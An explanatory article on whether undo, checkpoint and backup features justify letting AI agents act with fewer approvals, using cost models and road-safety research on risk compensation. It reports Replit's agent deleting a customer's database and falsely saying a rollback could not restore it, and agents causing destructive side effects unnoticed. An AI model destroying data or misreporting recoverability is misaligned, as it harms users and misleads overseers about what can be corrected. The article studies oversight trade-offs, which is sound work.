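# Undo features as a reason to give AI agents broader permissions

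## How undo features became an argument for agent autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run shell commands, edit files, query databases or call online services. Companies that sell agents have added undo features, such as saved copies of a project, restore buttons and database backups. These features have become a common reason for letting agents work with less supervision. The argument is that a mistake someone can reverse does little harm, so preventing it is worth less effort. The main objection, which comes from economics and from research on safety measures such as seatbelts, is that people who feel protected may take more risks. An undo feature that covers less than its users suppose could therefore leave them worse off than having none.

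### How an agent acts, and when it asks

For example, the owner of a twelve-person company might ask an agent to tidy its customer database by merging duplicate customers, standardising phone numbers and removing accounts that never placed an order. She would be both the user, who sets the task, and the operator, who decides which systems and passwords the agent can access.

The model can act on the database only by writing structured requests, known as tool calls. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that this loop can run for hundreds of rounds in one session. For the tidying job, the model might query the database for duplicates, write a script to merge them, check the result and then fix the script.

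The harness can pause for the user's approval between a request and its execution. In Copilot CLI, a terminal agent from the code-hosting company GitHub, the user typically gets three choices the first time the agent needs a tool that could change or run a file: allow this command once, allow the tool for the rest of the session, or refuse and suggest something else. In GitHub's own example, a user who allows the tool for the session when asked about deleting one named file also lets the agent run any other deletion command, including one that clears out the whole folder. Auto-approval removes the questions altogether. Copilot CLI has a command for it called `/yolo`, and the coding agent Cline has a "YOLO mode" that Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* labels as dangerous.

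People turn off permission prompts because there are too many of them and they are hard to answer. The owner of a small company can't tell from a line of database code which customers it will delete. Zhong and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which users either approve everything blindly or stop the prompts. Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it suggests that undo would often replace a reflexive click rather than a careful review.

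### What "undo" can mean

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of state. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, Cline saves the project's files after every tool use to a hidden second repository in Git, the standard program for recording versions of files. In the tidying job, such a checkpoint would restore an earlier version of the agent's merge script, but not the customer records the script merged if they sit in a database on another machine.

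For those, the owner needs a point-in-time restore, which returns the whole database, including other people's work, to a chosen moment, usually by loading an older backup and replaying the logged changes up to that moment. If the agent ruins the table at 2:00 and the owner notices at 6:00, a restore to 1:59 removes four hours of real orders unless someone copies them across.

Some actions call for a compensating action, which offsets the original without erasing it. Suppose the agent closes three hundred live accounts and the system emails each customer a notice. The company can reopen the accounts and apologise, but the customers have still read the notice. Software engineers have a standard design for this, the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) credits to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga usually splits a long job into steps, gives each step a compensating one, and runs the compensating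 steps in reverse order if something fails.

Staging instead keeps an agent's mistakes out of the real data until a person has looked at the changes. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, writes the agent's changes to a separate store and shows the agent the files as if those changes had been made. The real files stay the same until the user commits the changes, which the agent cannot do itself. A database can do something similar by holding a transaction open. Neither can recall an email that has already been sent.

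### From approving steps to judging results

The case for acting first and checking afterwards goes back to *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. At the time, people checked a model's code or commands before running them, which the paper calls "pre-facto validation". Patil and colleagues thought this was a poor use of human attention, because it is very hard to read code well enough to predict its effects. They proposed "post-facto validation", in which the action runs first and a person then judges the outcome. Instead of reading database code, the company's owner would look at the merged customer list, which she is far better placed to judge.

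Running actions without checking them first is tolerable only if someone can reverse or contain a bad one. GoEX, the software that came with the paper, tries to make both possible. For each call to an online service, it looks in a table for a call that undoes it. If the table has none, the model writes one, and GoEX records afterwards whether it worked. Patil and colleagues admit that this offers no guarantee, and they aim to let the model be wrong "at most once".

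For databases, GoEX lets the user choose between reversal and versioning. Under reversal, the model writes a command meant to cancel the original, and GoEX tests both commands on a small mock database that the model also generates. Under versioning, the database holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the user can undo the change before committing it, but it slows things down, and other users may have to wait. Reversal offers no such guarantee, and it would fail on the tidying job. The model writes the reversal from the original command and the layout of the tables, and neither records which orders belonged to which of two merged customers. Once the merge has overwritten that information, no command can recover it.

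For actions that can't be undone, *GOEX* falls back on "damage confinement", which in practice means limiting what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address and still keep the agent away from the bank. The paper's running example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, a mistake that undo mostly can't repair, and its remedy is to let the agent read email but not send it. In the original proposal, then, undo reduced interruptions but did not expand what the agent could reach. Patil and colleagues also call their preference for judging results "somewhat philosophical". They write that tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, but that with an audit report one may well want to check the process.

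Researchers have since built several systems of this kind. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions when it plans a job, and STRATUS, in which a dedicated undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverts them if things get worse. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its environment but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so the agent can try again with some idea of what went wrong. Before an operation's changes become final, EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), compares them with the changes a person approved. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every clean run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. *Parallax* (2026) pairs snapshots of local state with human approval for irreversible external actions, a division similar to the one in *GOEX*.

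Even so, little of the literature on agents covers recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and stored state, finds a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works, and undo for external effects such as payments is rarer still. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agents and found recovery clearly visible in 2, while the way the agent accesses its tools was clearly visible in 40. Both counts are weak evidence about recovery features that companies ship but don't describe.

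### What the vendors promise

Product documentation makes stronger claims. Replit, whose agent builds and hosts web applications, tells customers in *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* that "you never have to worry about losing your work" and compares checkpoints to save points in a video game. The same page later explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. Salesforce's *Checkpoints* explicitly links undo to permissions, listing as one use for its coding agent's checkpoints "Leverage auto-approve mode more confidently, knowing you can always roll back." The identical sentence appeared in Cline's documentation in April 2025, so the two are hardly independent evidence. Cline's current page makes the strongest claim, that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero".

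GitHub is more careful. Its instructions for Copilot CLI, as of June 2026, offer a way to "undo changes and restore your repository to a previous state", but do not present this as a reason to require fewer approvals. They also warn that rewinding erases the user's own later edits and cannot be undone. *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*, Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of checkpoints, says that they let users take on "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", but also that they miss changes made through shell commands.

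### The argument in steps, and the objection

The argument is that an undo feature lowers the expected loss from a mistake, so the company can cut review or widen the agent's permissions.

Some invented figures show how strong this is. Say one tidying run in fifty ruins the customer table, which would take 40 hours to retype but takes one hour to restore. The expected loss per run is 48 minutes without the restore and a little over one minute with it. If reading every prompt takes the owner half an hour and catches every mistake, it saves her time on average only when she has no restore.

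The arithmetic is correct, but the argument uses the word "exists" too loosely. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write that state back without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A backup that only the hosting company can load fails the second requirement. A perfect backup of a table fails the third if three hundred closure notices have already been sent from that table. Someone also has to notice the damage while the backup still exists.

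The objection is that people could become less careful once they know an undo is available. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) described this as moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears the losses. With rollbacks readily available, developers would have less reason to build good oversight into their agents and users would have less reason to monitor them, while whoever runs the rollback service would bear the losses from failures. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that if recovery is easy, a developer may also set the agent to act with less certainty about what the user wants, and the agent will then guess and fail more often.

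A consultant who lets an agent work freely on a client's database creates a moral hazard, because the client bears any damage. If an owner takes more risks with her own database because it has a restore button, the better term is risk compensation, since she bears the damage herself. Taking those risks doesn't necessarily leave her worse off. If the restore works, letting the agent attempt a rougher clean-up may be sensible.

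The change in behaviour causes harm when people overestimate how much they can recover, because they take risks based on that estimate. In the invented example, if the backup never included the customer table, the expected loss is 48 minutes again, but the owner has stopped reading prompts because she trusts the restore button. Had she never heard of the button, she would have spent 30 minutes on review and lost nothing. She therefore loses an extra 18 minutes a run on average because of her false confidence, and more if she has also taken on bigger jobs because of it.

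### Fewer prompts, wider access, less checking

"More autonomy" can mean several changes that people tend to run together, and undo supports them to very different degrees.

The mildest way to broaden an agent's permissions is to ask the user for approval less often. The agent works on the same table with the same password but no longer stops before each query. YoloFS is designed to work this way. Most commands run without a prompt, but the user still decides on sensitive accesses and reviews the accumulated changes at the end. In Zhong and colleagues' test of 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary setup and matched its 99% success rate.

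Wider access changes what can go wrong. If the owner also gives the agent access to the email account and the payment system, a backup of the customer table doesn't protect against the new risks. Cline's settings partly separate acting without approval from having wider access, with one switch for editing project files without asking and another for editing files elsewhere on the computer. YOLO mode turns on both.

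Another temptation is to skip checking the result. This undermines undo directly, because a person who never inspects the customer list never learns that it needs restoring. Post-facto validation was a proposal to move the human check to the end, and even Cline's suggested workflow for auto-approval includes a review of the final result. Shi and DiFranzo argue more generally that when stepwise supervision recedes, the work of verification moves elsewhere. In the YoloFS experiments, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, so only the user's review could keep it from reaching the real files.

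All of this depends on what people believe about recovery, and they can be wrong in either direction. They may think they can recover when they can't. Tabnine, another maker of coding agents, notes that its command-line tool creates no checkpoints in YOLO mode, so a user who turns off approval prompts because they trust the checkpoints will have none. People may also think recovery is impossible when it isn't. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database and wrongly told him that a rollback could not restore it. Believing that recovery is impossible makes people demand approval for steps they could easily reverse, and it can lead to further losses after an accident. An owner who believes her customer records are gone may start retyping them from old invoices, and a later restore would then overwrite everything she has typed.

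## Theory: when undo justifies less review, and when it backfires

### A cost model for skipping review

A simple cost model, with invented figures, illustrates roughly how reliable undo must be before it can replace review and which quantities matter.

Suppose an agent makes changes to a company's live database. A change goes wrong with probability p, and a mistake that nobody reverses does damage L. Undo works with probability r and costs k to use, mostly in staff time. The company can also have a person review each change before it runs, which costs c and catches a share d of the mistakes.

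Without review, the expected cost of a change is

U = p(rk + (1 − r)L)

The part in brackets is the average cost of a mistake. With probability r the company pays only for the restore, and otherwise it takes the full damage. With review, the company pays c every time and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so a change costs c + (1 − d)U. Skipping review is cheaper when U is less than that, which simplifies to

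dU < c

In other words, review is worth paying for only if it prevents more loss than it costs.

Suppose p = 1%, d = 80%, L = $50,000, k = $100 and c = $5. Review costs more than it saves when 0.8U is below $5, which means U is below $6.25. Since one change in a hundred goes wrong, the average mistake must then cost less than $625. Solving 100r + 50,000(1 − r) = 625 gives r ≈ 98.9%. If undo fails more often than about once in 95 mistakes, the company should keep reviewing.

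| Chance that undo works | Cost per change without review | Cost per change with review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no undo) | $500.00 | $105.00 |
| 80% | $100.80 | $25.16 |
| 95% | $25.95 | $10.19 |
| 99% | $5.99 | $6.20 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $5.20 |

Adding undo saves far more than dropping review afterward. If a company that reviews every change adds an undo feature that works 99% of the time, its cost per change falls from $105 to $6.20. Dropping review after that saves another 21 cents per change.

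Some companies will add undo and drop review at the same time, which could increase the damage from mistakes. Reviewed changes without undo do $100 of damage each on average (1% × 20% × $50,000), leaving aside the reviewer's time. Unreviewed changes with undo do the same damage when the average mistake costs $10,000, which happens when r is about 80.2%. Below that, the company was better protected with review and no undo. The threshold is close to the reviewer's 80% catch rate because, when restores are cheap, undo has to repair about as large a share of mistakes as the reviewer used to catch.

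An agent that no longer waits for approval will probably also make more changes. If it makes five changes for every one it made before, those five together can do no more than $100 of damage for the company to stay as safe as it was. The average mistake can then cost no more than $2,000, and r must be at least 96.2%. This comparison ignores the value of the four extra changes.

The 98.9% figure depends on how much damage a mistake does. At $500 per mistake, a $5 review isn't worth doing even without undo. At $5,000, undo has to work 89.3% of the time to justify skipping review, and at $500,000 it has to work 99.9% of the time. Undo can also be less reliable when review is poor. A tired reviewer who costs $5 but catches only one mistake in ten is worth dropping once undo works 90.2% of the time. But a tired reviewer may also cost less. A ten-cent glance that catches one mistake in ten breaks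 even when undo is perfect, because it saves a $100 restore once in every thousand changes.

Rules of this kind are well established. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) traces its rule to the classical theory of the value of information, in which an answer is worth seeking only if it improves the decision by more than the cost of asking. In the paper's example, a robot can ask a person who gives a right answer 80% of the time, a useless one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. A robot that diagnoses its own failures correctly 40% of the time should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting alone. If it is right 80% of the time, it should act alone, because the expected cost is then 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. The database model favors review more than this one does, because its reviewer never turns a good change into a bad one.

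*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads figures off financial documents. A person should check a figure if its probability of being correct is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the chance that it is still wrong after the check. Undo would lower this cut-off by reducing L. In the database example, the cut-off without undo is 99.79%, so changes that are right 99% of the time need review. If undo works 99% of the time, the average mistake costs $599 and the cut-off drops to 98.97%, so the same changes no longer need review.

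The database model also treats each change as separate, although an agent often builds on its earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this, so that the expected harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. When the baseline harm is a third of the cost of review, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When it is four fifths, that share falls to 8%. An undo feature that reduced the baseline harm from four fifths to one third of the cost of review would justify far more autonomy, though some review would still be worthwhile. The equation is conceptual and isn't based on measurements of real agents.

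### The chance of recovery after a mistake

In the database model, r is the chance that undo works given that the agent has just made a mistake. It can be much lower than the chance that a backup works on an ordinary day, because whatever ruined the data may have ruined the backup too.

Suppose the company tests its backups every month, and 99.5% of the test restores succeed. If r were 99.5%, skipping review would be right, since a $5 review would prevent only $2.80 of expected loss. But suppose one mistake in twenty also destroys the backup, perhaps because the agent was clearing disk space and deleted the backup files along with the customer table. Recovery then succeeds after only about 94.5% of mistakes (95% × 99.5%), and a change costs $28.32 on average without review and $10.66 with it. The monthly tests were accurate, but they never covered cases where the agent had deleted the backup.

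An average recovery rate also overstates the benefit of undo if undo works best on the least costly mistakes. If nine mistakes in ten cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $491,000, the average is still $50,000. If undo repairs all the small mistakes and none of the large ones, the recovery rate is 90%, but undo has removed less than 2% of the damage.

Recovery also depends on the installation, so a command that is harmless at one company can be ruinous at another. Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility as a contract that someone has to declare and keep. Their software labels an agent's actions by how far they can be reversed, but it doesn't make backups or restore them, so a label that marks an action as recoverable is reliable only if the operator's backups are.

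The cost of a restore, k, is also uncertain, because a restore can cause new damage. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent restarted from a checkpoint tends to write a request slightly different from its original, so an outside service may treat the retry as new and pay the same supplier twice. A restore can also bring back a permission that someone revoked after the checkpoint. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint and reuse their recorded results when the agent tries again. Without such a record, a restore that normally costs $100 could occasionally cost thousands.

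Few people who run agents could estimate r. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), a review of public reports on 50 agent harnesses and runtimes, found that checkpoints and Git-based undo were among the mechanisms with the weakest records of actual use.

### When someone else pays for the failure

In the cases so far, one company pays for the review, the restores and the damage. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Gurpriya Bhatia and Clifford Neuman of the University of Southern California consider what happens when different parties pay. An agent can only estimate what its user wants, so somebody has to decide how confident it must be before it acts without asking. A high threshold makes the agent ask many questions, which leads to approval fatigue. If failed actions can be reversed cheaply in the background, the developer has a reason to lower the threshold. The developer gets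 a smoother product, while others pay for the computing and infrastructure that constant rollbacks require and bear the wider risk they create.

With the invented figures, dropping review can benefit the developer while leaving everyone together worse off. Suppose the developer bears the full $5 cost of a prompt, because customers dislike prompts and leave, but only a tenth of the losses from mistakes. Dropping review then pays for the developer once undo works about 87.7% of the time, but for everyone together it still pays only above 98.9%. If undo works 95% of the time, dropping review saves $5 a change and adds $20.76 in expected losses, nine tenths of which fall on other people.

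Bhatia and Neuman also worry about how easy recovery affects steps that nobody can reverse. In their example, a user asks an assistant to secure a rented flat and allows it to pay a holding deposit and send the application documents. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the job, and the user loses the deposit. Software can release money set aside in a budget or cancel a pending charge, but it can't recover a forfeited deposit. If a developer lowers the agent's threshold for acting because most of its steps can be cleanly undone, the lower threshold also applies to paying the deposit, unless the agent uses a separate threshold for each kind of action.

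They do recommend requiring different levels of certainty for different actions, depending mainly on whether the action is reversible. This seems to conflict with their warning, since an agent that needs less certainty for reversible actions will guess and fail more often on them. The two positions are compatible if whoever sets the required level of certainty also bears the consequences of failures, and the penalty they propose is one way to arrange this. Every rollback, however clean, would permanently count against the reputation score of the agent that caused it, and that score would inform later decisions about trusting the agent. They compare this with aviation, where safety programmes record near misses even when nobody was harmed.

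The aviation comparison supports the record better than it supports the penalty. A developer whose agent loses standing with every rollback has a reason to avoid rollbacks. The developer could do that by reducing mistakes, or by leaving small damage unrepaired and unreported. The proposal also lacks a way to weigh a misspelt name against a deleted table. The score has to be stored where a rollback can't change it, or restoring the old state would erase the penalty along with the mistake.

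Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that the effect is a hypothesis and that nobody has yet measured it in working multi-agent systems. They borrow it from work on road safety by Peltzman and Wilde, and say researchers still dispute it there.

If the owner of a database knows the true value of r and pays for all the damage, it is in her interest to keep reviewing until undo works 98.9% of the time. She goes wrong only if she misjudges the figures, so better information about her backups would help her. It wouldn't change the decision of a developer, who may know r exactly and still gain by dropping review at 88%. Changing that decision requires a change in who pays, such as a contract that makes the developer liable. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, made a similar distinction for roads, arguing that safety policy should focus less on protecting people from themselves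 and more on sharing out the risk fairly.

### The doomed climber

There is a stronger argument that a safety measure can do harm even when everyone understands it perfectly. In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They think much of the work on making AI safe resembles the chalk. Their paper is about threats to humanity, not lost files, but they state the argument generally enough to try it out on undo.

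The argument has four premises. The AI is certain to fail eventually. The more powerful it is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Safety measures increase how powerful the AI can be expected to be when it first fails. Finally, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

At an error rate of 1% per change, an agent that makes 500 changes has a 99.3% chance of making at least one mistake. Even if undo works for 99% of mistakes, an agent that makes 10,000 changes at the same error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake that nobody can reverse.

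It is harder to show that later failures are worse. An agent that can reach only one customer table can ruin only that table, however many months of clean work come first. Cappelen and colleagues address this in a footnote, using the analogy of a climber. Once she is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further adds no damage, so the argument applies only up to that height. They doubt that AI in general has such a limit on damage, but a company's database agent does, as long as nobody keeps expanding its access.

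The premise about postponing failure depends on what counts as a failure. Chalk postpones a fall, whereas undo makes an agent's first mistake easier to fix without postponing it. The argument therefore fails for undo if any mistake counts as a failure, but it is much stronger if only irreversible mistakes count. For example, a company that has restored its data successfully twenty times might take that record as a reason to connect the agent to its payment system, and the first irreversible mistake could then be a very large payment.

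Cappelen and colleagues consider measures that soften a fall, such as safety nets, but doubt these would be enough against a very powerful AI. Nets depend on fallible people and equipment, and repairing damage usually takes much finer control than causing it. They point out that anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple is extremely hard. This describes three hundred mistaken emails fairly well, but not a damaged table with a saved copy, which takes about the same effort to load whether the agent damaged ten rows or ten million.

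They also argue that a safety net might do harm by spreading failures out in time, even if the average date of failure stayed the same. Suppose the damage from a failure grows with the square of the number of months the agent has been running. A failure in month six then does 36 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in month one or month eleven does 61 on average. This argument also requires the agent's reach to keep growing, because if the damage is capped at a fixed level, late failures are no worse than early ones.

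Cappelen and colleagues make exceptions for sterile surgical instruments and aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously make the things they protect more dangerous over time. They also accept ordinary ways of limiting damage unless these speed up the development of more powerful AI. They even allow that fixing handles to the rock "could be a great idea", since the handles would make the climb easier and let the climber slow her fall. A snapshot that works is more like a handle than like chalk, but undo resembles the chalk when people use it to justify giving the agent access to things the snapshot can't restore.

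A LessWrong commenter objected that the paper overlooks pausing, which they considered the main safety measure people were arguing for. A pause would keep the climber near the ground. A company could do the equivalent by adding undo and leaving the agent's access as it is.

### Why taking more risk can be sensible

People may have good reasons to take more risk when they have more protection, although the usual complaint about this risk compensation is that they "use up" the additional safety, as Hedlund puts it in a review of injury research. Someone who gains a working undo feature can go on behaving as before and be better off, because some of her mistakes now do less harm. If she knows the odds, bears the losses herself and still chooses to take more risk, she must expect to gain even more that way. For many users, the whole purpose of undo is to let them take more risk. For example,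 a writer with a saved draft can try cutting a chapter to see how the book reads without it.

In the earlier example of an agent that makes five times as many changes, five unreviewed changes cost $254.50 if undo works 90% of the time, compared with $105 for one reviewed change without undo. The company spends $149.50 more but gets four extra changes, so it comes out ahead if each is worth more than about $37. Reviewing all five with the same undo feature would be better still, since it would cost only $75.90. At this level of reliability, the case for skipping review therefore depends on reviewers being unable to keep up.

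*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the point further with a model of an AI laboratory that could lose everything. The laboratory chooses how far to push a risky system, which the post calls C, after other people have supplied an amount of safety S. In the simplest version it avoids disaster with probability e^(−C/S). If it does, it receives C plus b, where b is the value of life without the system, and after a disaster it has nothing. The laboratory therefore maximises

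e^(−C/S) × (C + b)

Pushing a little further adds to the prize but lowers the chance of getting it. The two effects balance at C = S − b if S is larger than b. The results for b = 1 are as follows.

| True safety S | Safety the laboratory believes in | Chosen C | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
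| 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% | 0.89 |

In the rows where the laboratory's belief is correct, more safety leads to more disasters and also to a higher expected payoff. The post gives an example from aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The same example shows the limit of this effect. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers have little to gain from reckless flying. How much extra risk people take depends on how much they were holding back. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* models the trade-off between safety and performance and reaches a similar result for AI companies. Small safety improvements may encourage cautious companies to become more reckless, while companies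 that were already pushing as hard as they could have no caution to give up, so they become safer.

Anthropic's users approve more than nine in ten of an agent's requests, so they restrict it little at the permission prompt. They may still restrict it considerably by limiting what it can access. For example, a user who approves every database command may keep the agent away from her bank account. If an undo button makes her bolder, she is therefore more likely to give the agent more access than to refuse fewer requests.

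None of this helps someone who misjudges how safe she is. In the last row of the table, a laboratory believes its system is twice as safe as it is. It chooses C = 3, which would be right if S were 4, and gets an expected payoff of 0.89. It would have got 1.21 with a correct belief and 1.00 without the system, so it ended up worse off for using the system, even though the system did raise S from 1 to 2. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that misperception can also work the other way and shrink the response to a safety measure.

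## What road safety and other fields show about risk compensation

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety, where researchers have argued about it for fifty years. They broadly agree that drivers respond to some safety measures by driving less carefully, but disagree about how much of the benefit this cancels.

### Peltzman and the American car standards

In the 1960s the United States began requiring car makers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. The economist Sam Peltzman tested this in 1975, using American accident data from 1947 to 1972. Vrolix's 2006 literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes his method. Peltzman estimated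 how deaths before the rules had varied with income, alcohol, speed, young drivers, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then projected the death rate forward from those years and compared the projection with the actual rate.

Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", in a passage from his paper that opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He found more pedestrian deaths and more accidents that only damaged property, as one would expect if better-protected drivers drove more aggressively.

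Peltzman explained this with a model in which people choose how intensely to drive. Driving fast saves time but adds risk. A safer car reduces that added risk, so people drive faster. They don't necessarily end up in more danger than before, because the faster driving may offset only part of the car's added safety. The model doesn't predict how large that part is, so the case for a complete offset depends on Peltzman's statistics.

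Other researchers soon criticized those statistics. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes Peltzman's reply, Joksch built a trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how such models can be misused. Any such projection compares actual deaths with a number nobody can observe. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies that had found substantially fewer deaths among people in cars.

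In a later study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981), Robertson examined individual records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, allowing for each vehicle's type and age. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars subject to the standards were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman reported.

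Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, stayed closer to Peltzman's method but extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some sign of extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), an article on HIV prevention, describes Peltzman's results as "proven to be erroneous". That goes a little too far, since Crandall and Graham found a much smaller version of the effect he was looking for.

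### Wilde's target level of risk

In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay at it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If a car becomes safer, its driver takes more risks until the danger feels the same as before. On this theory, known as risk homeostasis, compensation is virtually complete in the long run, and only measures that change the target, such as rewards for drivers who avoid crashes, can make roads safer.

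The usual example is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, because people drove very carefully, and returned to their earlier levels within a year. This is good evidence that people respond to danger they can feel, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because drivers would also have relaxed as they got used to the right-hand side.

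The main objection is that Wilde doesn't explain how people set the target or how anyone could measure it. Without an independent measure, a researcher can take whatever accident rate a country ends up with as the rate its people wanted. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor add that, under the theory, people can respond to a change in risk by changing how they act, switching to another form of transport or avoiding the activity. They found little empirical support for this three-part version. It is also hard to refute, because someone who finds no change in driving speed can always suppose that the compensation happened elsewhere.

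The seat-belt data also fit Wilde's theory badly. Vrolix describes a study of fifty American states from 1975 to 1987 in which belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, in line with engineers' predictions. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7%. Drivers there seem to have partly compensated for the belts by driving less carefully, which put pedestrians at more risk.

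Another model from 1982, by Klebelsberg, is more useful for thinking about undo. It separates objective safety, which is how safe people are, from subjective safety, which is how safe they feel. A measure does harm when it increases subjective safety more than objective safety. For example, clearing the view at a road junction can cause more accidents if drivers respond by crossing the junction much faster. An undo button that restores only project files does harm in the same way if its user feels that everything can be restored.

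### Anti-lock brakes on real roads

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

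According to Vrolix, the drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept less accurately to their lanes and more often caused somebody to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Their accident rate was slightly higher than that of the other drivers, though the difference could have been chance. Their riskier driving seems to have fully offset the brakes' effect on the number of crashes. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reads the study more favourably, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. Vrolix reports no difference in severity in a year of the taxi company's accident records, so it is unsettled whether the brakes made crashes less severe.

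An offset in crash figures doesn't always come from behaviour. In data from five American states, Evans found that anti-lock brakes made a car about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead on wet roads, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The likely reason is mechanical, since a car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room.

American government researchers found no risk compensation on ordinary roads. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent cars to twelve long-distance commuters for two months each. They disabled the anti-lock brakes for one of the months, hid every logo and dashboard light that would have revealed the system, and told the drivers that the study was about recording equipment. The anti-lock brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance,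 acceleration or lane changes. Twelve drivers are too few to rule out a small effect, but the same measurements did show the expected differences between younger and older drivers.

What the drivers knew about their brakes probably explains much of the contrast with Munich. Mazzae and colleagues describe an earlier test-track experiment in which some drivers heard an explanation of anti-lock brakes and practised emergency stops with them. Those drivers then drove faster. Yet 18% of drivers in a national telephone survey didn't know whether their car had the system. Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and have good reason to learn what the brakes can do.

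Misunderstanding a safety feature can also cause accidents, even when drivers take no extra risks. In a British survey by TRL, a transport research organisation, drivers who knew more about anti-lock brakes reported fewer accidents, and those who knew most tended to have about as many as drivers without the system. The American telephone survey found that drivers misread the pedal feedback when the brakes activated, which could lead some to take their foot off the pedal.

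### Seat belts and helmets

Seat belts are among the clearest cases of partial compensation. After Britain made front-seat belts compulsory in January 1983, analysts estimated in a statistical report for Parliament that casualties among car drivers had fallen by 23%, while deaths had risen by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They didn't rule out other causes for the increases.

Small experiments show the change in behaviour more directly. In one that Vrolix describes, people who first drove go-karts on a track without a seat belt drove faster after putting one on. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, by one of the experimenters, describes a Dutch follow-up on real roads with people who normally refused to wear belts. When they wore them, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. He still concludes that such behaviour doesn't cancel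 the benefit of protective equipment.

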